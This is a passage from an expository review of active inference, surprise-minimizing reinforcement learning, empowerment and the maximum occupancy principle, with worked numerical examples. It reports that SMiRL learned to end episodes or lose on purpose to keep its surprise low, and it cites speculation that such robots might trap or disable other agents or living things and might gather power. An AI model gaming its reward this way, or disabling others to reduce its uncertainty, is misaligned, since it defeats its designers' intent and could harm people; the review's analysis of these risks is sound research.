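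The precise-agent assumption also removes ambiguity. If outside events determine what the agent observes, knowing those events leaves no uncertainty about its observations, and the score consists entirely of risk. The version with a reward for information is only a lower bound on the score, and lowering that bound need not lower the score.

Da Costa and colleagues offer their theory partly as a description. They say that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some preferences. This helps compare models, but it doesn't rule out preferences for a dark room.

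In Da Costa and colleagues' simulation of the T-shaped maze, the designer sets the agent's preferences. The agent can win or lose $1,000 for each step it spends in an arm. The active-inference agent visits the cue first and ends with $1,000 for certain. An agent that maximizes expected money plus information is indifferent between the cue and the arms, because all of them reveal where the reward is. Da Costa and colleagues concede that charging this second agent $1 for waiting in the center and counting a loss as $1,001 would make it behave like theirs, but they object that nobody knows how large such adjustments should be in a complex environment.

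In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), Champion, Bowman and colleagues asked whether all the versions of expected free energy in use could be derived from one definition. They examined two candidates. The first, risk over observations plus ambiguity, yields all four common versions, including the reward for information, but they knew of no justification for it. The 2022 textbook justifies the second, risk over hidden states plus ambiguity, by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states. But this definition yields only two of the versions, neither of which includes the reward for information.

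The difference matters in the lamp example. Suppose the agent's preferences over states assign a probability of 0.2 to darkness with the food on the left, 0.2 to darkness with the food on the right, and 0.3 to each of the two lit states. At first the scores are the same as before, 0.916 for staying and 0.511 for looking. Once the agent knows that the food is on the left, staying scores −ln 0.2, or 1.609, and the lamp scores −ln 0.3, or 1.204. The lamp's score is lower by 0.405 nats in both cases, so this agent leaves it on forever. It prefers lit states, which have a total probability of 0.6, whether or not it knows where the food is. Ambiguity doesn't change this, because darkness is a perfectly predictable observation.

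Champion and colleagues also found that the definition with the reward for information restricts what an agent can prefer. Suppose a sensor reads "warm" 60% of the time in a warm place and 40% of the time in a cold one. A designer might want the agent to prefer that the sensor read "warm" 80% of the time, but no mixture of warm and cold places would produce that, because it would require a probability of 2 for warm and −1 for cold. The designer must either choose preferences that fit the sensor or give up the connection between the versions.

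### Curiosity as a prior

A group around Bert de Vries at Eindhoven University of Technology has obtained expected free energy from ordinary free energy by enlarging the agent's model. Some of its members had earlier subtracted an information term from free energy when the agent reasoned about the future. In the first version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, from April 2025, de Vries and colleagues called it inelegant to use different objectives for the present and the future. They instead kept one objective and added "epistemic priors" to the model.

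One of these priors assigns higher probability to plans that leave the agent's future state open, and another to states that produce predictable observations. A third favors observations in proportion to the exponential of the information they provide about the model's unknown parameters. With these priors, the ordinary free energy that the agent minimizes becomes the expected free energy of its plans plus a penalty for changing its beliefs.

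In the lamp example, the unknown parameter could be the side the food is on. Seeing the food provides 0.693 nats of information, and e^0.693 is 2, so the prior doubles the weight of seeing the food relative to darkness. The logarithm of this factor is the 0.693 nats that the free energy of the future lacked.

The derivation is correct, but the reward for information that it produces was already built into the priors. In the 2026 version, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries explain that they constructed the priors so that expected free energy would result. The priors also depend on beliefs the agent is still working out, whereas an agent normally has its priors before it infers anything.

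In their experiments, over 200 episodes in a T-shaped maze, the agent with epistemic priors visited the cue every time and always found the reward. Two agents without the priors never visited the cue and succeeded 48% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. In a second maze, the agent could settle for a safe place worth 0.33 or consult a cue and try for a reward of 1. The agent with the priors always consulted the cue and won the full reward. The agent that minimized ordinary free energy without the priors always chose the safe place.

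The priors did not help in a larger task, where the agent could see only the nearest squares of a grid and had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes with the priors, and in 89% without them when the researchers corrected ordinary free energy so that the agent did not plan as if it could control chance events. The agent came across the key and door as it moved around, so it hardly needed a special reason to look for them.

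Later work keeps the same approach. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) supplies an algorithm, which the original proof lacked, and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the priors to agents that are also learning how their surroundings work. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents planning as the result of "placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy". All of these treat the preference for informative plans as part of the agent's model. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* likewise calls the biased model on which expected free energy rests "a convention rather than a consequence of the framework".

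### Looking for a reason and looking for its own sake

Part of Seth and colleagues' answer still holds. As in the maze, an agent that can plan around what it will learn may look for information without any reward for it. Suppose the agent in the lamp example must choose a side in the next step, and its preferences assign a probability of 0.95 to being fed and 0.05 to going hungry. The agent switches on the lamp, because looking first gives an expected surprise over the two steps of 1.204 + 0.051 = 1.255 nats, while staying in the dark and then guessing gives 0.916 + 1.524 = 2.440 nats.

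Millidge and colleagues expected something like this. They treated each future step separately, and suggested that a proper derivation of exploration would need to connect the steps and include learning. They also left open whether exploration could be derived in continuous time, the setting in which the free energy principle was first formulated.

But an agent of this kind looks around only because the information is useful. Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room supplies everything the body needs, so an agent with purely bodily preferences would have no use for information there. Curiosity for its own sake could still make the agent look around, but nobody has derived that kind of curiosity from the aim of keeping surprise low.

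An agent rewarded for information may still have no reason to go anywhere. In the simplest continuous models, where everything changes linearly and the noise follows a bell curve of fixed width, an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty by the same amount wherever it goes. The epistemic term is then equal for every plan and cannot affect the choice. It matters if the agent's senses work better in some places than in others.

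## Machines trained to avoid surprise, 2018 to 2026

The simulated rat and the agent with the lamp lived in places where little changed, except that the food sometimes moved. Weather, predators and rivals keep disturbing real animals, and animals also change their own surroundings. Earthworms, for example, alter the structure and chemistry of the soil that later worms live in. Biologists call this niche construction. In 2018 two groups that included Friston described it as a way of lowering free energy. From 2019, machine-learning researchers trained programs to avoid surprise in games full of falling blocks and fireballs.

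### Surroundings that come to fit the animal

When people cut the corner of a park on their way to work, they flatten the grass a little, which makes the shortcut more attractive to the next person and eventually creates a track called a "desire path". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) simulates an agent that learns its way to a target location. In some of the simulations, the agent changes the ground by walking on it, though the agent's model does not account for this.

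In their model, running counts determine both what the agent expects to find at each spot and what the spot is like. In an invented example, a patch of grass starts with one count for "easy to cross" and three for "hard", so it is easy to cross 25% of the time. If each crossing adds one count for "easy", four crossings raise this to 5/8, or 62.5%. If the patch had started with counts of 100 and 300, four crossings would raise it only to 25.7%. The agent's expectations are updated in the same way, so large starting counts slow changes in either the agent's expectations or the spot itself.

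An agent with small counts learns the ground as it is. If the agent's counts are large and the ground's are small, the ground changes until it matches what the agent expected. In the simulations, agent and ground settled into different stable patterns depending on how readily each changed. Free energy can therefore be low because the agent has adjusted to the world or because it has altered the world. But this agent does not plan to alter the world, because its model does not include the fact that walking wears a path.

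*A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea across generations. Critics doubt that niche construction belongs beside natural selection as a cause of evolution. Richard Dawkins accepts that a good dam helps the beavers whose genes led them to build it, but regards the dam's effects on other species as by-products. Other critics point out that animals can alter their surroundings in ways that reduce their reproductive success, so the theory may not predict which alterations to expect. Constant and colleagues reply that adaptations and by-products can both bring an animal and its niche into closer statistical agreement. This gives them a measure of fit but does not answer the critics, because a closer statistical fit need not mean more offspring.

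### A reward for the familiar

In *SMiRL* (short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) note that people go to great lengths to shield themselves from surprise, building cities with homes and supplying them with water, food and power. They asked whether the same motive could teach a machine useful behavior. Their program gets no points for winning, and in its basic form nobody writes a preference distribution for it. It is close to the agent Thornton described in 2012, which only counts the signals it receives and should therefore block out its senses.

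At the start of each episode, such as one run of a game, the program has no record of what is normal. After every step it fits a simple probability distribution to the states it has met so far in that episode. Its reward for the next state is the logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to it:

reward = ln p(next state), where p is the distribution fitted to the states so far

The reward is the negative of surprise, so a program that maximizes its reward keeps its surprise low, which limits how varied its states can be.

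In Tetris, the distribution gives each square of the board a probability of being filled, equal to the fraction of earlier boards on which it was filled. A square that was filled on one in ten earlier boards adds ln 0.9, or −0.105, to the reward if it is empty on the next board, and ln 0.1, or −2.303, if it is filled. The reward for the whole board is the sum over its 40 squares.

The same board can therefore earn very different rewards, depending on which boards came before it. A program that saw only the board could not tell why its reward had changed, and standard learning methods assume that the reward depends on what the program can see. So Berseth and colleagues show the program its own distribution and the number of states it has met, along with the board. This also allows it to learn actions that change its future expectations.

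Suppose a robot that minimizes surprise can build a shelter. It has spent 12 steps outdoors and has met four kinds of weather three times each. To avoid probabilities of zero, it starts with one count for each kind of weather and one for the inside of a shelter. Another step outdoors has a surprise of ln(17/4), or 1.45 nats, while the first step indoors has a surprise of ln 17, or 2.83. If the robot stays indoors, the surprise falls to 1.44 nats by the fifth step, slightly below that of the weather, and to 0.59 by the twentieth. A robot that looks only one step ahead stays outdoors, but one that looks far enough ahead builds the shelter.

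### Tetris, fireballs and a cliff

The researchers compared SMiRL with two programs that seek novelty and with programs trained on each game's real objective. In Tetris, SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching the program trained to avoid losing. Blocks keep falling whatever the player does, so the board stays familiar only if the player keeps clearing rows. The novelty-seeking programs made increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse.

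In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. The researchers also trained a simulated humanoid robot. In one test the robot started out sliding towards a cliff and learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. In another it stayed on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. Agents trained to seek novelty learned to jump off both the cliff and the pedestal.

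The maze was a harder task, in which enemies chased the agent and it could escape to a safe room through doors whose positions changed between episodes. Looking for the doors made the early part of an episode more surprising, and SMiRL did not explore enough to reach the room until the researchers added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. It needed a similar bonus to learn a good walking gait on a treadmill. The bonus rewarded novelty compared with everything the agent had met in training, while SMiRL's own reward concerned only the current episode, so the two did not cancel out.

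Berseth and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the states each program visited, averaged over three training runs. The values can be compared only within a row. Some are negative because the entropy of a continuous quantity, such as the brightness of a pixel, can fall below zero.

| Game | Random play | Novelty-seeking program | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom, *Take Cover* | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
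| Doom, *Defend the Line* | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| *Assault* | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 |
| *Berzerk* | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| *River Raid* | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In Tetris and Doom, random play produces almost as much entropy as deliberately seeking novelty, and avoiding surprise greatly reduces it. The researchers call such worlds unstable and chose them for their main tests. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, SMiRL barely improves on random play, while seeking novelty raises the entropy considerably. The researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

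Even in unstable worlds, SMiRL did not always learn to survive. In Doom, it learned to end the episode as soon as possible because that brought back the familiar opening scene, so the researchers had to switch on "god mode", in which the player cannot die. In Tetris, it could keep entropy low by quickly stacking pieces into one tower and losing, so the researchers made the episode continue after a loss. Friston and colleagues assumed that an animal's model gives death a low probability. SMiRL's model does not include this assumption, and dying worked as a dark room until the researchers changed the games. The robot, however, still learned to avoid falling in the cliff and pedestal tasks when the researchers stopped ending episodes at a fall.

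The researchers could also give the program a goal by starting its distribution with a picture of a Tetris board. When the picture was a checkerboard, for example, the program arranged the blocks to resemble it. Initial data of this kind acts as a preference distribution, though new experience gradually dilutes it.

### The particles in the other room

In Tetris the program sees the whole board, so it cannot avoid a mess by looking away. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a world where the agent can, because it sees only the squares around it. The room on the left is empty, and colored particles move about in the room on the right. The agent can "tag" a nearby particle to stop it permanently. A version of SMiRL that minimized surprise only in its own observations often stayed in the empty room.

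Rhinehart and colleagues wanted the agent to care about particles it could not see. They gave it a world model, learned from images, that maintains a belief about the hidden state of the surroundings. When a particle is out of sight, the belief about its position becomes more uncertain. The agent's aim is to keep the entropy of its average belief over the episode low. By a standard identity, this entropy has two parts:

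entropy of the average belief = average entropy of the beliefs + average divergence of each belief from the average

The entropy of the beliefs is high when the agent does not know where things are, and the divergence is high when it knows where they are but they keep moving. The table gives the two parts, in nats, for a single particle that spends equal time in each of four squares.

| What the agent does | Entropy of beliefs | Divergence from the average | Total |
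|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the empty room | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Follows the particle and watches it | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Finds the particle and tags it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Watching the particle removes the agent's uncertainty but does not lower the total, because the agent's beliefs then change every time the particle moves. Only tagging lowers the total, and the agent has to find the particle before it can tag it, so one objective produces both information-gathering and control.

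IC2, the reward that worked well in practice, penalizes only the divergence of the current belief from the average so far, which amounts to the full objective plus a bonus for uncertain beliefs. On the simplified figures in the table, it would score the empty room as highly as tagging. Rhinehart and colleagues included the bonus to encourage exploration. The best agents in their tests used either IC2 or the full objective with a reward for information gain, while agents using the full objective without any bonus did less well.

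They also trained a separate program solely to collect data for the world model, rewarding it for exploring places where several copies of the model disagreed. Without this data, the model might not include the particles, and an agent that does not know about the particles has no reason to leave the empty room. Here too, the designers added curiosity, which the derivations of 2020 to 2026 did not produce from the free energy principle.

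The researchers used three kinds of test world. The two-room world had either two particles on a 5-by-5 grid or five on a 15-by-15 grid. In a circular Doom arena, the agent could turn and shoot at approaching monsters. In a three-dimensional room, it could freeze a bouncing box. The researchers trained each method three times for five million steps and then tested it in 150 episodes. In several of these worlds, IC2 performed nearly as well as expert programs with access to hidden information about the world.

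An agent that sought only information gain found the particles and watched them without stopping them. In Doom, it kept a nearby monster in the center of its view, presumably because the monster's movements were hard to predict. The IC2 agent turned steadily in one direction and shot the monsters. An agent that maximized empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine its later observations, did not learn to control the moving objects. Each method had three training runs, so the ranking of similar variants is uncertain, but the difference between watching the objects and stopping them is clear.

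### Calm worlds

All these results depend on something disturbing the agent. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that an undisturbed agent can keep entropy at a minimum by doing nothing. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* by using the same learning method in two worlds. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-minimizing agent learned to catch them, because each catch left fewer things moving. In a maze where nothing moved, it stood still.

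Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, prove a version of this result. They assume that every observation reveals which state the agent is in, although one state can produce many observations, as a room with flashing lights does. Then

entropy of observations = average noise of the states visited + entropy of the visits

The paper defines a dark room as a state with the least noise. Going to one dark room and staying there makes both terms as small as possible, so an agent that minimizes the entropy of its observations gets stuck there.

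An agent that maximizes this entropy has the opposite problem, because it favors noisy states. If it can divide its time freely, it spends time in each state in proportion to e raised to the state's noise. Suppose there are nine silent rooms and one room with a screen that shows 100 pictures at random, all equally often. The screen's noise is ln 100, so its room has a weight of 100 and each silent room has a weight of 1. The agent therefore spends 100/109 of its time, or 92%, in front of the screen. Machine-learning researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

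The proof also makes clear why SMiRL succeeded in Tetris, which has no dark room once losing no longer ends the episode.

### Seeking and avoiding surprise in one agent

Fickinger and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by giving one body two policies that take turns. The Control policy gets SMiRL's reward. The Explore policy gets the negative of the reward the Control policy gets on its next turn, so it learns to leave the body in situations that are hard to recover from.

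In one environment, a door connected a noisy room and a dark room. The Control policy first learned to walk to the dark room. The Explore policy then learned to go back to the noisy room and stand as far from the door as possible, so that the Control policy could not return in time. The Control policy responded by locking the door while it still controlled the body. Active inference had been illustrated with a homeowner who locks her door against an unexpected intruder, and here a program learned the same precaution against another policy that controlled the same body.

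During training, the combined agent visited all four rooms of a test world, while SMiRL stayed in empty rooms or turned to face the wall. The combined agent outscored the other methods in three of four Atari games. SMiRL scored highest in the fourth, *Freeway*, where the player has to avoid cars. The published curves show the best three of six training runs, so they overstate typical performance. The proof that the agent covers its world assumes that it can reach a dark room from anywhere within one turn.

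Zhao and colleagues' agent, MOSS, seeks surprise in the first half of each episode and avoids it in the second, with a separate set of skills for each. This is a simpler method, with no contest between policies. MOSS trained for two million steps without any task, then had 100,000 steps to learn each of 12 tasks with simulated robots. Its score on a standard average was 6% higher than that of the same program trained only to seek surprise. Most of the gain came from a four-legged robot, which scored 485 at running, against 376 with the surprise-seeking program. A two-legged robot scored 531 against 535. In Doom, where enemies cause the disturbance, MOSS outscored a program trained only to avoid surprise by 510 to 462 in one scenario and by 63,497 to 51,793 in another.

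MOSS switches by the clock and does not check whether its world is calm. Hugessen and colleagues made the agent choose. Before training, they measure the entropy that random play produces. At the start of each episode the agent decides whether to seek or avoid surprise, and afterwards it gets a score for the decision:

score = |entropy of the episode − entropy of random play| / entropy of random play

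Suppose random play has an entropy of 100, avoiding surprise lowers it to 90, and seeking surprise raises it to 130. Avoiding scores 0.1 and seeking scores 0.3, so the agent learns to seek surprise, though it still occasionally tries avoiding it. In the experiments, the agent learned to seek surprise in the static maze, where it found the goal, and to avoid surprise in Tetris, where it survived.

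In a large field with few butterflies, the agent caught almost all of them. When there were so many that even random play caught a lot, it learned to avoid them because that made a bigger difference. Its score rewards influence over entropy in either direction, so it is no longer a surprise minimizer in Friston's sense and is closer to an agent that values control for its own sake.

Results were mixed on games the researchers had not designed themselves. In simplified versions of *Freeway* and *Breakout*, the agent played about as well as one trained on the real score. In *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, good play and random play produce about the same entropy, so entropy is a poor guide to how well an agent is playing.

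### How far the control extends

The agents in these experiments took control of whatever made their surroundings unpredictable. They cleared blocks, froze particles and shot monsters. In the world with flashing lights, SMiRL and Fickinger and colleagues' agent both learned to press a switch that stopped the flashing, but the novelty-seeking program never did.

None of these agents had a reason to keep extending its control once the disturbance was gone. When the agent in the two-room world has tagged and located every particle, its entropy is at its minimum, so more control would not improve its score. Rhinehart and colleagues compare their agent to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules, which lets it do work. They call the connection informal, and it does not hold in their own test, because a tagged particle gives the agent nothing it can use elsewhere.

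However, the worlds were small and most episodes lasted only 100 to 500 steps, so there was little else to control. An agent with a world model that covered a whole city would have far more to stabilize than one that modeled five particles, and it might find resources useful for doing so. The experiments did not test whether such an agent would gather power in advance, which is the question behind later arguments about power-seeking.

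People can also be the source of the disturbance. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) simulated a program that sets hourly energy prices for office workers. Its main reward was for low energy costs, and they added SMiRL's reward for making the workers' consumption steadier from day to day. With a weight of 0.12 on surprise, the program learned in about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000. With a weight of 0.25 or more, it did worse than a program without the extra reward, possibly because it explored too little. The successful program pushed the workers' consumption into a regular peak just before the expensive hours. This suited the building manager, but it would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same.

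Rhinehart and colleagues write that if several robots used their method in the same place, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to reduce its uncertainty about them. They add that without safeguards, a robot might do the same to living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its future uncertainty more.

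## Control as an aim in itself, 2005 to 2026

Control was no longer useful to the surprise-minimizing programs once nothing disturbed them, but other researchers have built agents that seek control whether or not anything threatens them. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the standard measure of such control, called empowerment, in 2005. Friston and other supporters of active inference have since argued that their theory includes empowerment as a special case. If so, an agent that only avoids surprise might also seek control over its surroundings for its own sake.

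### Measuring control

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. Engineers use "channel capacity" for the most information that a noisy line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the signals, the world is the line, and the agent's own senses are the receiver:

empowerment = max over P(a) of [H(O) − H(O | A)]

H(O) is how uncertain the next observation is before the agent picks an action, and H(O | A) is how uncertain it remains once the action is known. The difference is the information the action carries about the observation. This amount depends on how often the agent uses each action, so empowerment is the largest value it can reach over all mixes of actions, P(a).

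The table gives the empowerment of an agent with four actions in five invented rooms.

| Room | Empowerment (nats) |
|---|---|
| Each action reliably takes the agent through a different door | ln 4 = 1.386 |
| The same, but two of the doors open onto the same corridor | ln 3 = 1.099 |
| Each action works 70% of the time and otherwise takes the agent through one of the other doors at random | 0.446 |
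| A sealed room, where every action ends the same way | 0 |
| A sealed room with a screen that shows random pictures | 0 |

The random pictures vary the agent's observations, but its actions don't affect them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the same two extremes: zero for an agent without control, and the logarithm of the number of outcomes for an agent with perfect control.

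According to *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), an agent's senses limit its control over its observations, so it can gain empowerment either by reaching more states or by telling them apart better. It might also tamper with its sensors, which would change its readings but nothing else. The paper therefore has a separate count for control that works through real changes in the surroundings.

Empowerment scores a situation but does not by itself tell the agent what to do there. In the first room, the mix of actions that maximizes the room's score uses each door a quarter of the time, but an agent driven by empowerment does not pick doors at random. It scores each situation it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest score. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani stress this difference in *Empowerment* (2013), and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic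 Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) repeats it.

Suppose an agent on an empty five-by-five grid can step in four directions or stay put. In two moves it can reach 13 squares from the center but only 6 from a corner, so its empowerment is ln 13, or 2.565 nats, in the center and ln 6, or 1.792 nats, in the corner. An agent that maximizes empowerment will therefore go to the center and stay there, because empowerment depends on how many squares it can reach, whether or not it visits them.

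Supporters argue that control over the environment is common to many animal drives. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people performing a control task found low empowerment frustrating and did better with more empowerment. That is some evidence that people like having control, but more control also makes most tasks easier, so the experiments don't show whether people liked the control itself or the easier task.

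### Is empowerment a special case of active inference?

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats active inference and empowerment as two ways of keeping possibilities open within limits. Kiefer quotes the claim that "empowerment is a special case of active inference, when we can ignore risk", that is, when all plans are equally risky. Theorists have made a related claim about idealized universal agents.

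The quotation comes from the appendix to *Sophisticated Inference*. There Friston and colleagues score the agent's whole mix of plans and multiply the ambiguity by a factor β:

free energy = risk + β · ambiguity − entropy of the plans

They then set β to a particular ratio:

β = uncertainty about which plan led to the final state / uncertainty about what the agent will observe there

The denominator is the ambiguity, so multiplying by β replaces the ambiguity with the numerator. The entropy of the plans minus the uncertainty about the plan once the final state is known is the information that plans carry about final states. The result is

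free energy = risk − information that plans carry about final states

If every plan has the same risk, an agent that minimizes this free energy maximizes the information, which Friston and colleagues identify with empowerment.

The algebra is right, but ordinary expected free energy has a β of 1, as they note. There is no general reason for the two uncertainties in the ratio to be equal. The formula also describes how an agent should spread its choices over its current plans, whereas an empowerment-driven agent looks for a place where it will have more choices.

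A hypothetical example shows the difference between these aims. An agent stands on the landing of a house. It can step into a closet, where all four actions leave it in the closet, or into a hall with four doors to four different rooms. It plans two moves ahead, so it has eight plans and five possible final locations. Its preference distribution gives each of them a probability of 0.2, and it always sees where it is. Every plan therefore has a risk of −ln 0.2, or 1.609 nats, and no ambiguity.

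| Agent | Chance of entering the closet |
|---|---|
| Ordinary active inference | 50% |
| The version in the appendix | 20% |
| Agent that moves to the place with the highest empowerment | 0% |

The ordinary agent gives all eight plans the same score, and half of them lead into the closet. The appendix's agent scores best when the five final places are equally likely, so it still ends up in the closet one time in five. The third agent always picks the hall, where its empowerment is 1.386, over the closet, where it is 0. Changing β cannot turn the first agent into the second here, because the agent always sees where it is, so the ambiguity that β multiplies is zero.

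Kiefer also offers a separate derivation, but it contains a slip. After defining empowerment correctly, Kiefer writes the information between plans and observations as the entropy of the plans minus the uncertainty about the observation given the plan. The second term should be the uncertainty about the plan given the observation. In a sealed room, an agent can choose evenly among four actions and know exactly what it will observe. Kiefer's expression therefore gives the sealed room 1.386 nats, as much as the room with four working doors, although the sealed room's empowerment is 0. An agent that followed the expression as written would be content to stay in the dark room.

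### Information brings control, and the agent spends it

A simulation gives better support for a link between the two theories. Wilson and colleagues, including Polani and Friston, simplified the T-shaped maze so that the agent had three actions: going left, going right and visiting the cue. One arm gave cheese and the other a shock. Once the agent entered an arm, it observed the same thing forever. The agent planned only one step ahead.

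Before it visits the cue, the agent expects cheese or a shock with equal probability in either arm. The two arms therefore count as one option, and the agent's empowerment is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. After the cue, it can choose to produce cheese, a shock or another look at the cue, and its empowerment rises to ln 3, or 1.099 nats. If it enters an arm before visiting the cue, its empowerment falls to 0. Wilson and colleagues conclude that designers need not add empowerment as a separate objective, because an agent that minimizes free energy gains empowerment by exploring.

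This result depends on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so each action already leads to different observations and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues simplified the maze partly for this reason.

Conversely, an agent usually needs some control to learn. *Prediction and Empowerment* considers agents that can adjust how they sense the world. It proves that if an agent's senses would never become good enough by themselves, the agent can remove all its uncertainty only if it has some control over them.

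But the agent in the maze gives up the control it has gained. After seeing the cue, it goes to the cheese, where its actions make no difference. An agent that valued empowerment would stay at the cue with all three options open and never eat. Wilson and colleagues distinguish the "potential" empowerment in these figures from "actual" empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. Their example is a footballer who could send the ball anywhere but, in front of an open goal, will only shoot. They write that an agent that loves cheese always has an actual empowerment of 0.

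In the published version of the paper, Kiefer accepts the underlying point that an agent so committed to a goal stops keeping its options open.

### Varied options and unsurprising observations

High empowerment requires a variety of possible observations, while an agent using active inference favors observations that its model makes probable. Kiefer calls this an apparent conflict and answers that the model stays fixed while the agent chooses its actions, so the agent pursues variety only within what its model allows.

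Empowerment depends on what an agent could observe, while surprise depends on what it does observe. Suppose a woman has keys to four rooms but always sits in the same one, and her preference distribution gives that room a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Her empowerment is 1.386 nats, and her surprise is only 0.030 nats per visit. If she used all four rooms equally, her empowerment would be the same, but her average surprise would be 3.46 nats.

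The two aims are therefore compatible, but low surprise gives her no reason to keep the other three keys. She would trade them for a slightly more comfortable chair, as long as nothing was likely to happen to her favorite room.

### Occupying the future

The maximum occupancy principle uses neither rewards nor preferred observations. Ramírez-Ruiz and others first circulated it in 2022, and *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. The paper proposes that animals aim to keep doing varied things for as long as possible, and that food and safety matter only because they allow this.

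The value of a situation is an expected sum over all future steps:

value = average of Σ γ^t · (H[action] + w · H[next state])

H[action] measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is at step *t*, H[next state] measures how unpredictable the result is, and w sets the weight of the second relative to the first. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so the near future counts for more. In most of the experiments w is 0, so only the variety of actions counts.

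With five actions always available and a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that chose among them evenly forever would have a value of ln 5 / 0.01, or about 161 nats. A dead agent has only one action, staying dead, so its value is ln 1 = 0, and the agent therefore avoids death without being instructed to. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the discounted value it expects to follow, so it becomes almost deterministic when it is starving and only one route leads to food.

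In one simulation, a mouse that followed the principle lured a cat around an obstacle to get at the food behind it. It went clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

Another simulation bears more directly on control. An agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet, whose position was part of the agent's surroundings. When w was 0, the fence was open about half the time. When w was 1, the agent almost always left it open, because a roaming pet made the future more varied. A surprise-minimizing agent would instead have a reason to close the fence.

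Kiefer objects that death has no entropy only because the simulation treats it as a single unchanging state. A real body decays when it dies, and its matter becomes much more disordered. An agent that maximized entropy should therefore find death attractive, unless it already distinguished itself from its surroundings and counted only the variety it caused. The objection seems fair against the principle as a theory of life. In a simulation, someone has to decide what death is like, as SMiRL's designers found when their program learned to lose on purpose.

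### Four rooms

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the three kinds of agent in an arena of four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. An agent could move in eight directions or stay still. Every step used a unit of energy, and an agent that ran out died.

The occupancy agent visited all four rooms. The empowerment agent, which looked five moves ahead, started in the middle of a room, where it could reach the most squares. It went to the food when its energy ran low, then returned to the middle, and repeated this indefinitely. The active-inference agent, which looked 200 moves ahead, also used only part of the arena, because it settled at the food.

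The researchers had given the active-inference agent nearly uniform preferences, with a small bump at the food. They prove that an agent that always takes the plan with the lowest expected free energy has a fixed best action in every situation, except when there is a tie. Any bump breaks the tie, so even a tiny preference for food ended the roaming. They also prove that such an agent behaves exactly like one that collects rewards when the world is deterministic and the agent can fully observe it.

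The comparison put active inference at a disadvantage. The agent could see everything, so it had nothing to learn, and Kiefer points out that the ambiguity term then has no effect. Kiefer also argues that active inference, properly formulated, should spread its choices over plans instead of always taking the best one. The proof does not cover an agent that draws its plans at random, as Friston's agents do.

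### Two food sources

The next study, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), addressed both complaints. It placed an agent on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, a full source had a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one had a 20% chance of refilling. The agent knew that both sources started full, but after that it could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. It could hold 30 units of energy, used one per step, and gained 15 by eating.

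The active-inference agent had preferences only about its position and energy. It preferred all states equally except running out of energy, to which the researchers gave a probability of one in a million. This is close to the condition under which active inference is supposed to become empowerment, and the active-inference and empowerment agents did behave alike. Both went to one food source and stayed near it, while the occupancy agent traveled between the two sources.

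But the two agents stayed for different reasons. The empowerment agent looked only five moves ahead, and the other source was eight moves away. Looking further ahead might have changed its behavior, but a ten-move horizon would have meant comparing 9.8 million action sequences in each state instead of 3,125, which the researchers considered too much computation.

The active-inference agent could plan about 100 steps ahead, so distance did not keep it in its corner. Its sensors reported on both sources at every step, but the report on a source was a coin toss unless the agent was standing there. Ambiguity was therefore 0.693 nats per step on a source and 1.386 anywhere else, and the agent's preferences did not offset the difference. If the sensors had shown a blank instead of a coin toss, the agent would have known just as much but would have had no such reason to stay. The agent thus stayed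 in its corner partly because of how the designers modeled a sensor with nothing to report.

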